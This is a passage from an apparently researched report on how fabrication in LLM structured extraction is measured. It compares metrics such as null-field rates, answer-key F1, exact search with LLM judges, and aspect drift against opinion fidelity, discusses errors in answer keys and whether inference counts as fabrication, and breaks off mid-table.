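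Once evaluators have an answer key, they can score every field against it and not just the null ones. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, do this with a metric called Faithfulness. For each value in the key, they compute an F1 score, which is the 2M/T similarity from fuzzy matching (twice the shared words, divided by all the words in the two values), except that the shared words can be in any order. Before counting, they ignore capitals and remove punctuation and articles. A value missing from the output scores 0. Faithfulness is the average over all the values in the key:

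Faithfulness = (1/|G|) Σ_p F1(key's value at p, model's value at p)

where G is the set of positions in the record at which the key has a value. The source doesn't appear in the formula. The metric measures how closely the model's words resemble the key's words, which can be quite different from faithfulness to the source.

One of their examples is a text about a "country music artist". A model wrote "American country music artist", although the text doesn't mention the nationality. The key's value has three words, the model's has four, and they share three, so F1 is 2 × 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.86. Applying the formula to more of their examples gives:

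| Key | Model's output | Supported by the source? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "country music artist" | "American country music artist" | no, "American" is invented | 0.86 |
| "15 to 35 years" | "25 to 35" | no, the lower age is wrong | 0.57 |
| "December 1st" | "First of December" | yes | 0.40 |
| "American" | "United States" | yes | 0 |

Both unsupported values score higher than both supported ones. Singh and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, that strict matching penalizes equivalent wordings, and they plan to add a comparison of meanings.

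The formula scores only positions in the key, so an extra invented value has no direct effect. But a separate rule for text sources gives the whole record a score of 0 if the overlap between positions in the output and the key is below 0.95. If the key has three values and the model adds a fourth, the overlap is 2 × 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.86, and the record scores 0. Adding the word "American" to an existing entry therefore lowers that value's score by 0.14, while giving it its own entry in a record this short reduces the whole record's score to 0.

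Singh and colleagues tested 21 models, 20 of them on the meetings. Value Accuracy is the share of values that match the key exactly:

| Source | Records | Best Value Accuracy | Best Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 5,000 | 0.830 (GLM-4.7) | 0.887 (GPT-5.4) |
| Text from PDF pages | 209 | 0.672 (Gemma-4-31B) | 0.837 (Gemma-4-31B) |
| Transcripts of meetings | 115 | 0.237 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.464 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

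The low scores on meetings don't mean that the best model fabricated half of its output, because a model also loses points for omissions and for correct answers that differ from the answer key in wording or order. One question, for example, asks for the key technical decisions and the tasks assigned in a meeting, which people could summarize correctly in many ways.

The ranking includes Singh and colleagues' own model, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall. A less obvious conflict is that Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came fourth, drafted the answer keys for the Wikipedia passages. Human reviewers accepted or edited the drafts, but some of the model's wording may have survived, which would help it in a comparison based on shared words.

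### The laptop record against a key

Suppose the schema for laptop reviews has five fields: price, performance, weight, battery life and screen. A human would fill in the first four from the review and leave the screen null because the reviewer doesn't mention it. Llama 3.2-3B also extracted nothing about the screen, so it filled none of the null fields and its fabrication rate by this measure is 0%.

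The invented opinion, "Good quality for price", is in a field where the answer key does have a value, "the price feels a bit high". If the field can hold only one opinion and the software keeps the first, the invention counts as a wrong value. Its F1 is 2 × 1 / (4 + 4) = 0.25, because the two opinions share one word, "price". If the software keeps the last opinion, the real complaint replaces the invention and the comparison shows no error.

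When a field holds a list, a fabricated value appears as an extra item that is not in the answer key. Ferguson and colleagues use a language model to pair each extracted item with one in the key, and they count any item left over as a potential hallucination. This method would correctly flag one opinion in three, but it reintroduces the LLM judge that null fields were supposed to make unnecessary.

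### Inventions in filled fields

The null-field rate would also be zero for the discharge letter with the swapped doses, because the key has a value for both doses. A record can therefore have a low rate and still contain many false values in the fields where the key has a value.

How much fabrication this measure misses depends on the documents. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) had models summarize 100 reports of mechanical thrombectomy, an operation to remove a clot from an artery in the brain, and checked the output of the best four by hand. Between 23% and 25% of each model's summaries contained a hallucination. In 45% of the hallucinations, the model gave the wrong side for the reopened vessel, and in another 31% it named the wrong vessel.

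In a structured record, the side and the vessel would nearly always be filled fields, so about three quarters of these hallucinations would count as wrong values and a null-field metric would ignore them. Eminovic and colleagues' wider use of "hallucination" seems right for their purpose, since "left" is unsupported if the report says "right" and could badly mislead a doctor who relied on it. But their figure of 23% to 25% can't be compared with the 2.63% from the sensor study, because theirs is the share of summaries with any kind of false statement and the sensor study's is the share of fields with one particular kind.

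Counting every wrong value as a fabrication would go too far in the other direction, because many wrong values are slips in copying. Pelgrom and Grahn (2025), in *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, tried to separate the two by cause. GPT-4o and ARIA, an open model, read photographs of 3,000 Swedish receipts, and Pelgrom and Grahn compared five fields per receipt with a key. They sorted the mistakes into three groups:

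| Cause | GPT-4o | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to identify the requested information | 138 | 4,124 |
| Found it but presented it wrongly, for example with a misread digit | 403 | 605 |
| Gave a word or number that seems to come from the training data | 103 | 129 |
| **Total** | **644** | **4,858** |

The last cause is the closest to fabrication. Out of all 15,000 comparisons, GPT-4o invented a value in about 0.7% and ARIA in about 0.9%. These cases account for 16% of GPT-4o's mistakes but under 3% of ARIA's, because ARIA made many more mistakes overall, most of them fields it left empty.

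This sorting requires human judgement about where a wrong value came from, which nobody can observe directly. Pelgrom and Grahn hoped that software could do it by measuring how similar the wrong value was to the correct one. A similarity threshold of 60% separated the first two causes perfectly, but the inventions fell on both sides of it. Of GPT-4o's 103 inventions, 85 were above the threshold, along with all the misread values. Most of GPT-4o's inventions were company registration numbers, so a number the model had made up could look like a slightly misread one.

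Their study also excluded all comparisons where the key was empty, the only ones a null-field metric counts. If a receipt had no registration number and GPT-4o supplied one anyway, the table doesn't include that fabrication.

### Errors in the answer key

All these comparisons assume that the key is correct. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, dispute this for three public datasets, which cover financial news, leases and personal information. Many apparent errors by the models they tested turned out to be errors in the key. In the financial dataset, annotators extracted a type of information from some texts but not from equivalent ones. Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which sells software for finding such errors. Their examples make the problem credible, but they publish no error rates that would show how large it is.

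From five samples of 100 records, Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the answer keys for the Wikipedia passages still contained errors after people and a language model had checked them. They corrected the errors they found and reviewed all the PDF and meeting records individually.

A 3% error rate in the answer key matters little when the best model gets 17% of the values wrong, but it can badly distort the measured rate of a rare error such as fabrication. Suppose a key has 1,000 null fields, and annotators overlooked a value in the source for 30 of them. A model finds those 30 values and also invents values for about 12 of the 970 fields that really are null, a fabrication rate of 1.2%. The evaluator counts all 42 values as fabrications and reports a rate of 4.2%, more than three times the true one. A model that invented values just as often but found fewer of the 30 would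 get a lower reported rate.

Answer keys can also contain values that the source lacks. When a Bayer report left out a detail, the curators sometimes took it from other company records. A model that correctly left the field empty then appeared to have missed a value, while a lucky guess would have counted as correct.

Even an answer key without mistakes can be too narrow. On one receipt, the total was 180 kronor but the card payment was 179.90, and the key accepted only the second figure. Pelgrom and Grahn discarded mismatches like this one, in which the model's answer was defensible. This cleaning reduced GPT-4o's mismatches from 1,133 to 644.

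Roig's method avoids most of these problems because the facts exist before the documents are written. But the documents come from templates, so they are probably tidier than real reports and leave less room for reasonable disagreement about what they contain. With real documents, people have to decide whether a field is null, and they can change their minds. In the sensor study, the experts sometimes accepted a value that GPT-4o had inferred and changed the answer key to match, so the value no longer counted as a hallucination.

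## Whether rewording and inference count as fabrication

Changing the answer key to match an inferred value makes sense only if a value can be correct without the document stating it, and evaluators disagree about whether it can. Some want a record to copy the source, so they count every departure from its wording as fabrication. Others count only content that the source doesn't support.

One argument for requiring extracted text to be copied verbatim is that anyone can check a copy without making a judgement. Another is that small rewordings sometimes change the meaning, as when a model turned "what we do best" into "what we did best". But a copied phrase can be useless outside its document. If the subject of a triple is "it", for example, a database user can't tell what the triple is about.

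Developers therefore often instruct the model to reword. *ETAMem* (2026) describes a chatbot memory system whose prompt instructs the model to replace all pronouns with names and to include the cause of a state "when inferable". Suppose Anna writes, "My exam is tomorrow and I can't sleep." A model that records "Anna can't sleep because her exam is tomorrow" has followed the prompt, but a search for that sentence in her message finds nothing.

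### Two rates for the same output

*LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* applied both standards to the same triples. The researchers used Volvo's 2024 annual report and the first-quarter 2022/23 report from Elekta, which makes radiotherapy equipment. They split each report into five-sentence chunks and gave each chunk separately to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick, both since superseded, along with an ontology and some worked examples.

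The strict check searched the chunk for the exact subject and object of each triple. The second check began with the same search but passed everything it couldn't find to an LLM judge. The judge received the chunk and the name, and decided whether the name was present in a different form. For Gemini's triples from the Volvo report, the results were:

| Check | Subjects counted as hallucinated | Objects counted as hallucinated |
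|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 65.2% | 22.5% |
| Exact search, then LLM judge | 1.6% | 0.24% |

The judge accepted about 98% of the subjects and 99% of the objects that the search had rejected. The researchers also checked the rejected names themselves and concluded that the vast majority were correct but written differently.

The study attributes many of the false alarms to coreference, the use of different expressions for the same thing. Where the report has a pronoun or leaves the subject out, the model tends to write an explicit name. Coreference can't be the whole explanation, because a name copied from elsewhere in the same five-sentence chunk would have passed the search. The rejected names must have been changed in form or have come from outside the chunk. One of the study's examples turns "EBIT margin was 3.4 (4.9)%" into a triple with the subject "EBIT_margin" and the object "3.4%",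 neither of which a verbatim search would find. The study doesn't report how many of the false alarms were of this harmless kind.

Subjects failed the search far more often than objects. The researchers suggest that financial prose often uses passive constructions that omit whoever acted, so the model has to supply a subject. Objects are more often amounts, dates or names of financial instruments, which it can copy. The gap was smaller after the judge's review, but subjects still had the higher hallucination rate in every configuration with any hallucinations.

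### An ontology made from the report

The study also compared two ways of making the ontology. In the first, the researchers wrote one ontology by hand from the Volvo report and used it for both companies. In the second, Gemini made a separate ontology for each report. Before the extraction, it read the report chunk by chunk and proposed the relations and entity types needed to describe each chunk.

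With the handmade ontology, 7.3% of Llama's relations for Volvo and 10.6% for Elekta were not on the list, compared with none with the induced ontologies. All of Gemini's relations were on the list with both kinds of ontology.

This result follows largely from the design, because Gemini built the list from what the same text required, though Llama could still have ignored it. The same output containing the relation "driven by" could count as a hallucination under a list that lacks the relation and as correct under an induced list that includes it. The researchers also argue that the induced ontologies were shorter and left less room for confusion, which might explain why subject and object hallucinations fell too. But they didn't measure recall, so a model that extracted fewer facts would also have looked more faithful.

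### How far to trust the judge

The drop from 65.2% to 1.6% depends on the judge's decisions. The researchers checked ten of them at random and found all ten correct, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval for the judge's accuracy of about 69% to 100%. If 31% of the accepted subjects were wrong, the true rate of subject hallucination would be about 21%. Nothing in the study suggests that the rate was so high, but ten decisions are too few to rule it out. The researchers would have had to check about 370 without finding an error to raise the lower limit to 99%.

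Even a perfect judge could miss false triples, because it was asked only whether the name is present, not whether the triple is true. Another of the study's examples reads "Net cash was SEK 27.1 (27.5) bn". In annual reports, the figure in brackets is usually the previous year's. A triple that gave this year's net cash as SEK 27.5 billion would fail the exact search, but a judge asked only about presence could reasonably accept the amount. The false triple would also pass the other checks, since the relation is on the list and the subject is in the text. The 1.6% is therefore good evidence that Gemini rarely invented names, but weak evidence of how often it combined them wrongly.

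### More than one correct wording

The same problem arises when an answer key contains only one wording for each value. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Single Ground Truth Is Not Enough*, studied this in restaurant and laptop reviews. For one review, the key gives "guacamole" as the aspect and "lacks quality and taste" as the opinion. A model that answers "lacks quality" gets no credit under exact matching.

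They used GPT-4o to add alternatives to the keys of four test sets, in three steps:

1. Look for other forms inside the original answer. From "n't worth", the model produces "not worth" and "worth".
2. Extend the answer with neighbouring words from the review, which gives "not worth waiting" and "worth waiting".
3. Remove every candidate that doesn't fit the original aspect or sentiment, doesn't occur in the review, or overlaps with another answer. This removes "worth" and "worth waiting", which turn the complaint into praise.

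Three people checked a sample of the expanded answer keys and judged between 93.5% and 99.0% of the answers valid, depending on the test set. With these keys, the F1 scores of four general language models rose by 9.8 points on average, while those of three smaller models trained for the task rose by 2.3. The smaller models had less to gain because they had learned from the datasets how much of a phrase to include. On one set of restaurant reviews, GPT-3.5-Turbo was 4.5 points behind the best smaller model with the original key and 6.2 points ahead with the expanded one.

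The lesson about answer keys doesn't depend on the models, which are old. Treating every mismatch as a fabrication would have counted many of the general models' correct answers as fabrications. Scoring with the expanded keys also matched human judgments of the models' answers more closely in most cases, although agreement was still poor in some. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on that same set of reviews, Cohen's kappa rose only from 0.08 to 0.18.

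These alternatives mostly differ in where a phrase begins and ends, but in chemistry, two correct names may share almost no characters. In *LeMat-Synth*, Lederbauer, Betala and colleagues (2025) extracted synthesis procedures for materials from scientific papers. To compare experts' ratings with those of LLM judges, they first had to pair each material an expert had named with the same material in a model's output. Text matching can't pair "HA" with "Ca10(PO4)6(OH)2", though both stand for hydroxyapatite, the main mineral in bone.

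Text matching alone found between 39 and 48 pairs for each judge. When a language model also proposed matches for the remaining names, the count rose to between 75 and 93. Lederbauer and colleagues weren't counting fabrications, but anyone who did so by text matching would count each missed pair twice, once as a material the model had omitted and once as one it had invented.

The looser matching introduced some errors of its own. An expert judged all 19 high-confidence matches correct, but only 15 of the 19 medium-confidence ones. Two of the four mistakes left out part of a material, for example by pairing "LaAlO3/SrTiO3", a combination of two compounds, with "LaAlO3" alone. The expert also checked 13 pairs that the matcher hadn't proposed and found that 4 were real matches.

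### Values that nobody wrote down

Unlike rewording, inference adds content. The financial study is inconsistent about one kind of inference, which is naming a subject that the sentence leaves implicit. It illustrates its definition of subject hallucination with the triple "The Group", "reports metric", "Net cash", taken from a sentence that doesn't mention the Group. Later, it describes using explicit names for "implicit or pronominal subjects" as faithful to the text, and by that description "The Group" is a correct reading.

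Both positions are defensible. An annual report is mostly about the group, so the inference is probably right. But it often also includes separate accounts for the parent company, with a different net cash figure, and a five-sentence passage may not show which accounts it comes from.

The experts in the sensor study faced similar choices, because the prompt didn't specify whether information a reader could infer counted as missing. Some of the 38 fields almost require inference. For example, a paper that describes a sensor on a wristband may never state that the device is wearable, but leaving that field empty would be unhelpful.

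The experts accepted a few of GPT-4o's inferences, but Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues also describe a case in which a person made the inference. A paper had used air pollution data from the Shanghai Environmental Monitoring Center, and the answer key listed the centre's fixed monitoring stations as the device. GPT-4o listed no device. One expert called this an error because the data must have come from monitors. The other replied that the paper described a database, not a sensor, and they changed the key to match GPT-4o's answer.

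Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they don't follow a clear rule. The experts accepted the model's inferences but rejected one of their own. Each decision brought the key closer to the model's output, which the experts could see as they decided. Writing a rule before anyone saw the output would have prevented any suspicion that the output had influenced them.

Inferences about people go further from the text. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave twelve models three facts about each of 150 fictional users and asked for six pieces of personalized writing, such as a dating profile or a description of the user's home. Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't one of the twelve, split the responses into claims about the user and gave each claim one of four labels:

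| Label | What the user said | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | went rock climbing and found it "amazing" | enjoys rock climbing |
| Reasonable inference | watched anime until 4 a.m. | might be a night owl |
| Stereotype | works as a software engineer | has a modern, functional apartment |
| Fabricated | went rock climbing and has a cat | wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure |

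A reasonable inference is one common-sense step from the evidence. Sun and colleagues call stereotypes and fabrications "over-inference", which made up 35% to 49% of claims, depending on the model. The label doesn't depend on whether a claim is true. One fictional user likes cooking Italian food but hasn't mentioned it, so a claim that he likes it would be true but still count as over-inference.

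These rates are a poor guide to extraction, because a model can hardly describe an apartment it knows nothing about without inventing details. Over-inference was 57.8% in that task and 27.0% when the models suggested a birthday gift. Sun and colleagues also asked the models directly what they could infer from the three facts, a task much closer to extraction, and the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect.

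A plausible inference may not be traceable to any particular passage. *SimInter* (2026) builds profiles of film viewers from their behaviour and from interviews, and human raters scored the profiles' claims separately for support and for grounding in the evidence. They judged every claim about why people watch films to be at least partly supported, but only 47.1% to be grounded. For claims about what viewers like in a film, all were at least partly supported and 81.7% were grounded.

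The danger is greater when such claims become the answer key for later tests. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark based on real conversations, rejected 37.0% of the 7,176 claims that its extraction had proposed about users. More than half of the rejected claims cited no evidence. Others recorded hopes as facts, as if someone who wanted to learn Spanish already spoke it. If these claims had stayed in the key, a model that left them out would have appeared to omit something, and one that made the same mistake would have scored a point.

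### The rule behind each metric

Three more entries for the laptop review show how the metrics differ. The first, "slightly expensive", rewords the complaint about the price. The second, that the reviewer uses the laptop for work, is an inference from "too short for long hours of work". The third, that the reviewer is on a tight budget, is a guess based on the complaint about the price.

| Method | "slightly expensive" | "uses it for work" | "on a tight budget" |
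|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | fabrication | fabrication | fabrication |
| Opinion Fidelity Rate | slightly lower score | lower score | lower score |
| Claim check | supported | depends on the checker | unsupported |
| Answer key | wrong unless the key lists this wording | fabrication if the annotators left the field null | fabrication if the annotators left the field null |

ADR and ontology conformance have no rule for any of these because neither uses the source. The second entry is the hardest. It is unsupported under strict entailment, since someone could make the same complaint without using the laptop for work, but a checker that allows one common-sense step would accept it.

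The right rule depends on what the records are for, so it can't be determined by a metric. A company that wants to know who buys its laptops may welcome the second entry, while a court that needs to know what a witness said should reject it. The task definition has to state which inferences the model may make. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) uses an unusually explicit prompt, which encourages the model to infer attributes of a user and give each one a confidence score. Scores range from 0.9 or more for what the user clearly stated down to 0.1–0.29 for what is "very speculative but plausible". A guess scored 0.2 is then a correct response to the prompt, and anyone who wants only stated facts can filter it out.

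That design is weak because the model grades itself. Sun and colleagues also asked the twelve models to label their own claims. Qwen3-8B labelled 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge labelled 48.7% of them that way. Kimi-K2.5 labelled 58.2% of its claims as over-inference, compared with the judge's 43.1%. A filter based on these self-labels would remove too little from Qwen3-8B's records and too much from Kimi-K2.5's.

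Labels from people can avoid this, provided they mark inferences separately from both copies and inventions. Readers can then apply whichever rule suits them. Averaged over the twelve models, the four labels in Sun and colleagues' study give three different fabrication rates for the same text:

| What the rule allows | Share of claims counted as fabricated |
|---|---|
| Only what the user said | 74.1% |
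| Also reasonable inferences | 41.6% |
| Also stereotypes | 31.1% |

The labels seem clear enough to use. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers and chose the same label as the judge, out of four, for 89.8% of them. Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring labels. With only one annotator, the study can't show how often two people would agree. Labelling a few hundred of the subjects that the exact search rejected in the Volvo report the same way would show how many Gemini had reworded, how many it had inferred and how many it had made up.

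## Whether the metrics agree on which system fabricates least

A stricter or looser rule about inference changes a system's fabrication rate. That would matter less to someone choosing between systems if every metric put them in the same order. The laptop record gives some reason to doubt this, because its scores range from perfect to poor:

| Metric | Score | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect Drift Rate (ADR) | 0, the best possible | the invented opinion |
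| Exact search | 1 of 3 opinions not found | a copied opinion under the wrong aspect |
| Opinion Fidelity Rate (OFR) | about 0.90 | an invention that resembles the review |
| Claim-level precision | 2 of 3 claims supported | the missing weight and battery life |
| Null-field rate | 0%, the best possible | inventions in fields that the key fills |
| "Faithfulness" in *The Structured Output Benchmark* | 0.31 | the difference between inventing and omitting |

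The OFR is again based on an assumed similarity of 0.7 for the invented opinion. The last score uses the metric of Singh and colleagues, which compares a record's words with those of the answer key. Its value depends on two assumptions, that the software keeps the first opinion about the price and that the record lists its empty fields. This is the only score in the table that falls when a model omits something, and here the two omissions lower it more than the invention does.

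The metrics can also rank two systems in opposite orders. A model that copied the complaint about the battery instead of inventing praise would score better on OFR and claim-level precision, but worse on ADR if "battery life" weren't on the list.

### Drift and fidelity in HADSF

Nie and Sun published ADR and OFR for the same ten models on the same three sets of reviews, which makes it possible to compare the two rankings. In this table, 1 is the best rank, meaning the lowest drift or the highest fidelity:

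| Model | Musical, ADR | Musical, OFR | Industrial, ADR | Industrial, OFR | Yelp, ADR | Yelp, OFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 9 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Llama 8B | 10 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Llama 70B | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
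| Qwen2.5 32B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 5 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On musical instruments, the squared differences, from the top of the table to the bottom, are 1, 16, 25, 1, 36, 9, 1, 1, 9 and 1. They add up to 100, so

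ρ = 1 − 600/990 = 0.39

The same calculation gives a correlation of 0.72 for industrial products and 0.05 for Yelp. These correlations were calculated for this report from Nie and Sun's scores, and Nie and Sun don't report them.

With only ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could easily arise by chance, and only the correlation for industrial products is higher. The models are also related, since eight come from two families and the other two are based on models from those families.

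Still, some of the disagreements are large. On musical instruments, Qwen2.5 3B had the third-lowest drift but the second-lowest fidelity. On Yelp, the 8B DeepSeek model had the third-lowest drift but the lowest fidelity, while Llama 8B ranked ninth on drift and third on fidelity. The choice of metric matters most for those who need a small model, because among the largest models, Qwen2.5 32B ranked first or second on both metrics in all three datasets.

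Chance probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because each metric ranks the models fairly consistently across the sets of reviews. The ADR rankings for the three sets correlate with one another at 0.79, 0.79 and 0.88, all higher than any of the three correlations between ADR and OFR. The OFR rankings for the two sets of product reviews correlate at 0.94, but less closely with the Yelp ranking (0.61 for musical instruments and 0.50 for industrial products).

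### Metrics and their names

A metric can give consistent rankings and still measure something other than its name suggests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapt a test for this from the social sciences. Two measures of the same concept should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and measures of different concepts should correlate less strongly (discriminant validity). They ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The accuracy score of BBQ, which is meant to measure social bias, ranked the models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks.

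By this test, ADR and OFR seem to measure different things, at least on the musical instruments and Yelp data, as one would expect of two metrics that cover different parts of a triple. But Nie and Sun treat both as measures of how severely a model hallucinates, so which model is worst depends on the metric. On Yelp, Llama 3B is worst by ADR and the 8B DeepSeek model is worst by OFR.

A narrower name can prevent this confusion. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026), a study of speech recognition, uses a program that flags a transcript mainly when it shares no run of four tokens with the correct text. The researchers found during validation that the flag covered far more than hallucination, so they named the result the "divergence rate".

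The term "aspect drift" is similarly modest, although "drift" has other meanings. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the distance between a model's answer to an open question and an expert's answer, as rated by 47 people. Automatic similarity metrics explained less than 2% of the variation in those ratings. The paper's drift figures, which run from 47% to about 80%, measure something different from ADR and can't be compared with an ADR of 0.05.

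Some hallucination detectors flag expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) report this in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, where they re-evaluated published methods on question answering. They argue that a hallucination is a confident error, so "I don't know" isn't one. The same fault would be serious in extraction. A detector that flagged "unknown" more readily than "cooling system failure" would give the better score to the model that made up a cause for the overheated motor.

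### Prompts that improve one metric and worsen another

The best prompt can also depend on the metric. Nie and Sun tested four prompts on Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.3-70B, with and without worked examples and with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. Asking for reasoning reduced drift (lower ADR) but often reduced fidelity too (lower OFR), most clearly on the two sets of product reviews.

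Nie and Sun attribute the lower OFR to speculation about the reviewer's opinions. This is plausible, but the model may also have reworded more after reasoning about the review, and either would lower OFR. The larger model largely avoided the trade-off. With both examples and reasoning, it had its lowest ADR and kept a high OFR.

This experiment is hard to reconcile with the claim in the same work's case study that step-by-step reasoning reduces harmful hallucinations. The case study compares one faithful output produced with reasoning, one produced without it, and the laptop record. Each output comes from a different model and a different review, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The prompt experiment is better evidence because it changes the prompt and keeps the model the same.

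The results for the two DeepSeek models, trained to reason at length, only partly match those of the experiment. Both had lower drift than ordinary models of the same size, but only the 8B model had lower fidelity on all three sets. The 14B model's fidelity was slightly higher than that of Qwen2.5 14B on the product reviews and lower only on Yelp. These two models account for much of the disagreement on Yelp. Without them, the correlation between ADR and OFR there rises from 0.05 to 0.50, while the other two correlations hardly change.

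Worked examples had opposite effects on different metrics in *TextMineX* by Zhou, Solmaz and colleagues (2025), who extracted triples from reports on landmine clearance in Cambodia. They tested five models with five prompts. One prompt had no example. Each of the other four had one, either a sentence or a paragraph, which used either the task's ontology or an unrelated one. They checked subjects and objects against the text and relations against the ontology, much as in Text2KGBench.

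The prompt without an example often led to more hallucinated subjects and objects but fewer hallucinated relations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that examples add noise that interferes with the choice of relation. If an example uses another ontology, the model may copy a relation from it, though that wouldn't explain errors after an example with the right ontology. Nie and Sun's results also suggest that examples can interfere, since prompts with examples but no reasoning gave the highest ADR. Examples may show a model how closely to follow the text while distracting it from the list it must choose from.

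Zhou and colleagues also ranked the five models in two ways, by a combined score based on an answer key and by an LLM judge. With GPT-4o as the judge and a basic prompt, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.4. An instruction to judge fairly raised this to 0.9, and shuffling the order of the models' answers raised it to 1.0. With Llama 3.1-70B as the judge, the correlation stayed at 0.4 under all three methods. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five lowers the correlation from 1.0 to 0.9, so small differences mean little, but the rise from 0.4 suggests that the order of the answers had influenced GPT-4o.

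Even the perfect agreement is weak evidence about fabrication. The combined score averages four measures of similarity to the key with one hallucination measure, so fabrication makes up only a fifth of it. A human annotator made the key by filtering and merging outputs from GPT-4o and Llama 3-70B. These two models also scored highest, at 93.13 and 93.24, and may have benefited from a key based on their own outputs.

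### Comparisons with human labels

When metrics disagree, human labels can help to show which one is right. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, made the broadest comparison of this kind, which they subtitled "The Mirage of Hallucination Detection". It covers four datasets and 37 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The six types of metric were:

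- overlap of words
- similarity of embeddings
- trained evaluators of consistency and grounding
- a method that generates questions from the output and compares the answers with the source
- classifiers of whole responses, namely an entailment model called Critic and GPT-4 as a judge
- an ensemble of several metrics

On average, GPT-4 agreed best with the human labels, scoring 0.74. The ensemble scored 0.72, and the trained consistency evaluator scored 0.50, about what guessing would give. These scores aren't strictly comparable, because Kulkarni and colleagues used one measure of agreement for yes-or-no metrics and another for graded ones. Scores also varied widely between datasets. Critic, for example, scored 0.83 on one set of dialogues and 0.49 on another.

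Correlations between the metrics were mostly weak or absent. In some cases, two metrics appeared to agree because both labelled every response a hallucination, on datasets where most responses were hallucinations. The metrics also gave conflicting results for particular models. Gemma models often declined to answer, so they scored poorly on embedding similarity, which rewards resemblance to the source, but well with Critic and GPT-4.

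All these tasks were question answering or dialogue based on a source, and extraction may be easier to check, because its outputs are short and have a fixed form. The models and the judge are also old. A later study of question answering shows that the problem has outlasted them. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had a person label 900 answers, 300 from each of three small models, as factually correct or hallucinated. They then labelled the same answers automatically by comparing them with short reference answers. Their error counts make it possible to work out the hallucination rate that each method would give each model:

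| Source of the labels | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| ROUGE-L (shared words in order) | 30.3% | 31.3% | 28.0% |
| BERTScore (similar embeddings) | 44.3% | 49.7% | 47.3% |
| Strict entailment model | 96.0% | 95.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4, asked about support | 81.0% | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, asked about correctness | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% |

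According to the human annotator, Gemma hallucinated least and Mistral most. ROUGE-L puts them in the opposite order, although its three rates are too close together to mean much. BERTScore ranks Gemma worst. GPT-5.4 matches the human ranking with either prompt, even though the first prompt produces rates that are far too high. A metric can therefore rank models correctly even when its hallucination rates are badly wrong, and a rate that seems roughly accurate for one model doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

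The entailment model's high rates reflect its criterion more than any fault in the model. It flagged anything the short reference answer didn't support, including true details, whereas the annotator judged truth. Valjakka and colleagues note that support is often the right criterion for tasks based on a source. That applies to extraction, where support is checked against the full document instead of a short reference answer.

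Studies closer to extraction have mostly looked at overall quality. *Beyond String Matching* (2026) compared automatic scores with human scores for 518 tables extracted from PDF files. The best rule-based metric correlated with the human scores at 0.70, and the weakest LLM judge at 0.76. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) found that people and metrics ranked the models quite differently in one of two settings. The paper suggests this was because people cared more about clear and correct claims than about complete lists. Neither study shows whether the metrics would agree about fabrication alone.

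*ConstructCIE* (2026) separates the types of error in phrases extracted from construction accident reports. Hallucinations made up at most 3.7% of the Qwen models' errors, while 43% to 53% were phrases that came from the report but matched nothing in the answer key. Searching the report for each extracted phrase would therefore miss most of these models' errors. Comparing the phrases with the answer key would count them all, so the two methods could easily give different rankings of a Qwen model and a model that invents more phrases but otherwise picks the right ones.

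### How averaging can change the order

Formulas that use the same counts usually agree better. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), which tested whether language models know who wrote academic papers, computed three hallucination rates from the numbers of correct, invented and missing authors. The rates correlated above 0.98 and ranked the fields of research identically. Yet one formula gives 0 whenever all the errors are of one kind, so a model that named every real author and added five invented ones would get a perfect score. The high correlations suggest that such one-sided errors were rare in that test.

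Averaging is a less visible choice, and it can reverse a ranking even if everyone agrees on which triples are fabricated. Suppose two models each extract one triple from a short review and nine from a long one:

| | Fabricated in the short review | Fabricated in the long review | Average of the two reviews | Share of all ten triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
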